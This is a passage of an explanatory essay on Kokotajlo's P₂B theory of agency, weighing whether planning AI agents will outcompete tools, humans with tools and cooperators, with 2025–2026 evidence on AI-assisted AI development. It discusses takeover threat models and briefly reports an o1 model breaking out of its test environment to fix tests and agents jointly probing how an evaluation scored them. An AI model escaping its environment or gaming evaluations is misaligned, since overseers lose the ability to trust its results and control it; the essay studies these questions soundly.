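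The revision makes the theory easier to test. The December definition of "agent" included planning, so nothing could count as an agent without it. After the revision, the link between planning and large loops is an empirical claim that could be false. Plants are an awkward case, since they have spread over much of the land without planning. The claim needs a measure of size that ranks a company above a forest, and Kokotajlo doesn't give one.

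### Broader classes than agents

Alex Flint had already proposed a broader class, optimizing systems. These tend to reach one of a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting points, even if something disturbs them on the way. For example, a ball in a valley rolls to the bottom after a push, and a team building a house replaces a wall that someone removes in the night. A tree keeps growing after losing a branch, though it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A satellite knocked out of its orbit doesn't return, so it isn't an optimizing system.

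Flint describes this class as larger than the class of goal-directed agents. It includes the ball, even though the ball gathers nothing. It also includes the system formed by a person working to make money and the surrounding economy, although a bank balance has no upper limit and so no fixed point to settle at. Flint's definition also risks being too broad. Some readers pointed out that a metal bar whose temperature evens out would seem to qualify.

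The pseudonymous writer Veedrac shifted the emphasis away from agents in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). In its story, someone asks a language model with no goals of its own for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the model for ideas, have it write code for each one and run the code. The program is a crude agent, and if someone ran it, it might improve itself. The model proposes it only because it is a good answer. Veedrac argues that the danger comes from optimization strong enough to find such answers, and that an agent is a way of using that power.

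Kokotajlo attributes more of the power to the loop, and the story partly supports this view. The language model is no smarter at the end than at the beginning, and the growth comes from running it repeatedly and keeping the results. One critical reader of the essay raised a related objection: real plans require thinking during execution, so it is misleading to separate a plan's quality from the agency needed to carry it out.

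Even so, Kokotajlo suspected that Veedrac and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had the deeper theory, and hoped that his own might be a useful step toward it. When he gave the sequence lower priority, he named two posts, Veedrac's essay and *Agency and Coherence*. *Agency and Coherence* describes hypothetical replicators with random reflexes. Some turn one situation into another and back again. Those whose reflexes all push the same way reach useful situations more often and leave more copies, and once they are common they can exploit the rest.

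Kokotajlo wrote in June 2022 that his theory was "definitely a beta version at best". He had offered analogies, intuitions and models but no proof or decisive empirical study, though he still thought the theory was on the right track.

### Would a slightly better fire take over?

Kokotajlo relies on the fire comparison most in his argument about AI systems slightly more capable than people. He imagines a city that is already burning, where a wizard lights a small purple fire in one corner. This "Magefyre" is a little hotter than ordinary fire, throws its sparks further, burns its fuel faster and catches on more materials. Kokotajlo expects it to end up burning more of the city than the ordinary fire does, unless the city burns down before Magefyre has time to grow, or Magefyre starts among large ordinary fires that use up the fuel around it.

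By analogy, he supposes that agents differ in how quickly and robustly they accumulate resources that help them accumulate more. Small differences in this would lead to very different outcomes, and sooner than people expect. An AI system could come out ahead overall while being worse than people at important things. In his example, the system needs 100 times as much computation as a human brain and 100 times as much experience to learn anything, and it can't process images or control a body. But its developer can run 100,000 copies that share what they learn, so together they soon know more about strategy and persuasion than any human group opposing them.

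How much the exceptions matter depends on the fires' starting sizes, their growth rates and the fuel available. Suppose the ordinary fire starts 1,000 times larger and grows 1.5-fold per cycle, while Magefyre grows 1.8-fold. Magefyre gains on it by a factor of 1.2 each cycle and draws level after about 38 cycles. By then the ordinary fire has grown about 5 million-fold, which is more than most cities have fuel for. If the fuel runs out once the ordinary fire has grown 1,000-fold, which takes 17 cycles, Magefyre is still about 45 times smaller. To draw level in that time, Magefyre would need a large advantage rather than a slight one, growing 2.25-fold per cycle.

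Magefyre could still overtake ordinary fire because it can burn more kinds of fuel. If it can burn stone after the wood is gone, it needs only about 7 more cycles to overtake an ordinary fire that has stopped growing. A newcomer with a small advantage is therefore more likely to win if it can use resources that the incumbent can't.

Kokotajlo also compares agents with strains of the virus that causes COVID-19. Omicron quickly displaced Delta despite starting with far fewer hosts. Viruses suit his argument better than fire does, because people who recover can catch the disease again, especially from a strain their immunity doesn't recognise well. New hosts keep appearing, so a small advantage has time to compound.

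Some resources agents compete for are like hosts in this respect. Customers spend money every month, and a newcomer can compete for it each time. A controlling share in a company is more like burned wood, because a newcomer can't buy it unless the owner agrees to sell.

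## Whether planning agents outcompete tools, people with tools, and cooperators

Kokotajlo wrote his sequence to support two predictions. The first was that once human-level AI agents became possible, they would be able to win every important competition, such as those for money, power and knowledge, against the combinations of people and AI tools that existed at the time. The second, which he called "agency as byproduct", was that some plausible training methods would produce agents even when the designers weren't aiming for them.

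Both predictions rest on the claim that better planning helps with almost any goal. Kokotajlo added that resources build up faster around better planners. Anyone who selects strongly enough for systems that learn quickly and do well in many environments will therefore get agents, unless they take clever and costly steps to avoid it. Kokotajlo was arguing against people who thought that tool AIs, which do a bounded task for someone and pursue no goals of their own over time, might do most valuable work better and more cheaply.

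### Many services or one agent

Drexler (2019) developed that view at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that people value AI for its services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. AI systems that help develop other AI systems would create new services. Since these systems could supply whatever people asked for, including agents for bounded jobs, he saw little practical reason to build a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. AI would still speed up AI development, but the improvement would come from many separate systems.

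Drexler thought so many people wanted to build general agents that it would probably happen unless someone prevented it. In 2023 he added that language models had brought general agents closer than he had expected, and had weakened his argument that fitting so many abilities into one system would be too complex.

Drexler has kept his main claim, however. According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a deep rejection of anthropomorphism is central to his thinking. Animals evolved under pressure to survive, but developers train AI models to perform tasks. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would favour gaining resources and preserving itself, but says that finishing an assignment on time and on budget isn't such a goal. This fits the earlier grow-then-spend example, in which a planner with little time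 left gains nothing by growing first. The newsletter Import AI (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services.

One reader of Kokotajlo's last post thought that Kokotajlo and Drexler might not disagree. On this reading, Drexler wanted to avoid only agents whose goals cover a large part of our world, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and not agents that care only about some remote mathematical universe. This interpretation surprised Kokotajlo, who wasn't convinced that a remote goal would stop an agent from taking over if it could. The P₂B definition doesn't settle the issue because it doesn't specify how much of the world a goal covers.

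### Why tools might turn into agents

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push people from tools to agents, partly because agents are faster. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up everything else can at most double the program's speed.

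How much this matters depends on how much of the delay comes from people. One commenter on Drexler's picture thought that a person in the loop need not slow things down much, since the AI would do most of the thinking. If people account for only 1 per cent of the delay, Amdahl's law allows a hundredfold speed-up. Drexler also argued that people could guide and monitor AI research without taking part in its fastest steps.

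Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think and which databases to consult will learn more from the same resources. Gwern also argues that an agent should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can do anything a tool can by restricting itself to giving answers. One writer, asked about the essay, expected specialisation instead, with very large models trained on fixed data supplying most of the intelligence and agents drawing on it.

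In a 2021 report on the risk from power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith considered systems that plan and are strategically aware, meaning that their world models are good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. He estimated an 80 per cent chance that, if such systems become possible and affordable, there would be strong incentives to build them, mainly because they would be so useful. The other 20 per cent came largely from the chance that specialised systems would do even the work that seems to need planning. He thought people had often been wrong when they argued that AI must do a task the way humans do it.

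Kokotajlo thought Carlsmith's estimate of 80 per cent was too low. But Carlsmith was estimating the probability of a weaker claim than the rise of P₂B loops, because his planners need not improve themselves or have goals between tasks. Someone could accept his figure and still doubt that self-sustaining agents will win every important competition.

Carlsmith also gave an example that narrows the disagreement between Drexler and Kokotajlo. A company could use one system to generate business plans, another to predict their earnings, a third to predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide up the work. None of these systems is trying to maximise the company's earnings, but together they plan towards that goal. The whole arrangement is a planner under P₂B's behavioural definition, even if none of its parts is. Drexler and Kokotajlo still disagree about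 how open-ended the goals of such arrangements will be and whether people can keep a useful role in them.

### The automobile analogy

Kokotajlo compared agents to automobiles, meaning machines that move themselves. A factory could move its goods by conveyor belt, vacuum tube or a line of cranes, and one of these is best for some jobs, but for most it is easier to use a vehicle that carries the goods while moving itself. The cargo does nothing until the vehicle arrives. Similarly, he suggested, an agent stores its goal safely and mostly ignores it while gathering data, money and power, then turns to the goal once it has plenty. He added that observers often can't tell what an agent wants until it stops gathering resources, just as they often can't see what a vehicle is carrying until someone unloads it.

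People are passengers in this analogy. A dirt bike uses its rider's strength and balance, but a powerful vehicle gains nothing from its passengers' muscles. Kokotajlo expected that people would likewise contribute little to the work of powerful agents, even those that served them faithfully. He hoped that faithful agents would then prevent anyone from building unfaithful ones. Otherwise competition might remove the passengers too, as drones without cockpits might outcompete aircraft that carry a pilot.

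Kokotajlo also used the analogy against Carlsmith's 20 per cent. When steam engines were too heavy and weak to move themselves, a sceptic could have taken this as a sign that self-moving engines would never matter much. Kokotajlo thought someone at the time could reasonably have been more than 90 per cent confident that they would be useful if anyone managed to build them. Similar doubts about AI agents might therefore deserve a probability below 20 per cent.

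A reader objected that Kokotajlo was underestimating hindsight bias. Everyone now knows that cars succeeded, so it is hard to judge how confident anyone should have been beforehand. And if Carlsmith was right to give 80 per cent, doubts as strong as his should turn out wrong about four times in five, so one case where such doubts were wrong proves little. Kokotajlo had also cited the military value of portable computers, but the reader replied that in 1950 it was reasonable to expect central computers to do the work and send out the results.

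Kokotajlo withdrew the word "portable" and said he had meant the analogy only as a defence, to show that Carlsmith's doubts need not keep anyone's estimate below 90 per cent. He conceded that it would not persuade someone who doesn't share his intuitions about the past, and suggested that a future technology might make a better example. Given that concession, the analogy illustrates how a general-purpose agent could be useful but gives little independent reason to expect that it would be.

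### People with better tools

People might stay ahead of AI agents because better AI would also give people better tools. Kokotajlo answered that agents can use the tools too. When a reader asked about a tool AI connected directly to someone's brain, he agreed that tools can enhance people a great deal and that regulation might keep certain tools from AI agents. He expected that without such rules, people would build agents that had all the latest tools and were more powerful than even enhanced humans. He compared this to cars replacing horses even though breeding and horseshoes had improved horses.

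Part of this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. Kokotajlo wrote that AI can do whatever the human in the loop is doing, but faster and better. Another reader noted that if that is true of every possible action, AI is already superhuman by assumption. The question is when the claim becomes true, and for which tasks.

His prediction is about the time when human-level agents first become possible, but his argument is about what happens as their power keeps growing. In chess, these two stages were about ten years apart. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For years afterwards, people still contributed a lot in "advanced chess", where they play with a computer's help, by choosing among the moves that programs suggested. Gwern dates the change to around 2007, when wins increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. People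 now mostly help by preparing openings. Chess therefore supports Kokotajlo's view of who wins in the end, but people with tools stayed competitive for years after a machine could beat the best player.

### Cooperation as a rival explanation

In 2022 Ivan Vendrov questioned whether planning and power-seeking explain success at all. He proposed that the world selects more strongly for cooperation, by which he meant seeking exchanges that benefit both sides instead of conflicts that only one side can win. He expected future AI systems to be good at both planning and cooperating, but thought selection for cooperation might undermine the usual arguments for power-seeking.

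His main evidence was biomass, the amount of living matter. He wrote that bacteria, plants and fungi make up more than 99 per cent of it and have little agency. After he roughly adjusted for size and speed, humans and social insects, especially ants and termites, stood out. Ants don't plan, but huge numbers of them work together. People also cooperate across generations by passing on language, mathematics and the scientific method.

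Some of Vendrov's figures need correcting. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that plants, bacteria and fungi hold about 97 per cent of the carbon in living things, and animals about 0.4 per cent. Vendrov put humans at roughly half the biomass of large animals, and livestock at most of the rest. In the 2018 estimates, humans account for about 36 per cent of mammal biomass and livestock for about 60 per cent. The corrections don't affect his point about plants and bacteria, but they show that biomass is a poor measure of power, since farm animals outweigh the people who breed and eat them.

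Vendrov also thought that recent AI favoured his view. Language models learn from human culture, and he wrote that more agentic methods such as deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, had become relatively less important. That remark is now out of date, since *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists task-oriented reinforcement learning among the sources of current models' goal-directed behaviour. Vendrov had suggested, though, that agentic methods might overtake learning from culture once AI had learned most of what people know.

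One commenter replied that cooperators usually form groups that compete as agents. Cells joined into bodies, and people into tribes, with boundaries between them and their rivals. Competition between groups was so fierce that each had to develop some collective agency to survive. Vendrov answered that symbiosis is common in nature and crosses such boundaries. Another commenter warned that a group can cooperate internally while exploiting outsiders, as humanity does with cows and chickens. Vendrov later acknowledged that a superintelligence built on coalitions might respect human values no more than people respect ants' values.

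P₂B can accommodate much of this, since recruiting allies is one of the maxim's routes to more planning. A planner that gains more from trade than from conflict should trade. Vendrov listed conditions that favour cooperation, including repeated dealings, good communication, and rivals who are easy to hurt but hard to destroy. Some of these would not hold for an AI system powerful enough to ignore punishment. His evidence is a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's later claim that very large loops tend to have planners directing them, because ant colonies, like plants, spread across the world without planners.

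### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, much as in the later years of advanced chess. These experiments used older systems, and most didn't involve agents working through long tasks.

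A 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggested that AI assistants were slowing experienced programmers down, even though the programmers thought they were working faster. Partly because of that result, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2029. Later reports were more favourable. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI agents and developers together completed a complex code migration six times faster than had been possible a year earlier. This shows the value of the combination, but not whether the agents would have done better alone.

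*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective. It mentions OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It also says that companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. Carlsmith was therefore right about the incentives, but because companies train for agency deliberately, it is hard to tell whether agency would have appeared anyway as a byproduct of making systems more effective.

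METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had acted together mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. This can be read as P₂B on a small scale, since agents can plan for success more easily when they know what counts as success.

Much of AI development at Google DeepMind still depends on people. By September 2026, AI was making 91.3 per cent of the company's code changes, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge code were "fully autonomous", and even these could include up to two rounds of human instructions. For the other 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote central parts. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in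 its own AI progress.

The 88 per cent is a share of changes, not of time. If people's contributions took only 5 per cent of the time, Amdahl's law would still allow up to a twentyfold speed-up. The lack of any clear speed-up is therefore more informative than the 88 per cent, and it suggests that something other than writing code limits the pace. Huxiu points to months-long training runs, the supply of chips and the time it takes to build data centres.

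In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term means AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. His statement is compatible with a steady pace of progress if each advance is harder than the last and AI's help makes up the difference. But the pace could also be steady if AI helped very little.

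The evidence from Anthropic points more clearly to feedback. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Taken literally, this means progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

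Even a real doubling in the speed of progress doesn't show that the process sustains itself. Suppose AI help cuts the time needed for an advance from twelve months to six. If the resulting system cuts the next advance to three months, the feedback is growing stronger, but if the next two advances take five and a half months and then five, it is fading. We can't tell which is happening from a single estimate of the average pace.

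Salvaggio, and Drexler in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, both ask what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. At present, the best answer seems to be the whole laboratory. Its models help write the code for their successors, its sales and investors pay for more computers, and its staff decide what to try next. This fits Kokotajlo's description of a P₂B loop, but also Drexler's picture of improvement spread across many systems. DeepMind's staff could continue without its AI models, though more slowly, as they did before they had them, whereas about seven in eight merge requests now depend on human work. The strongest loops so far are therefore organisations of people with AI tools and agents, a kind of hybrid that Kokotajlo expects independent AI agents to outcompete eventually.
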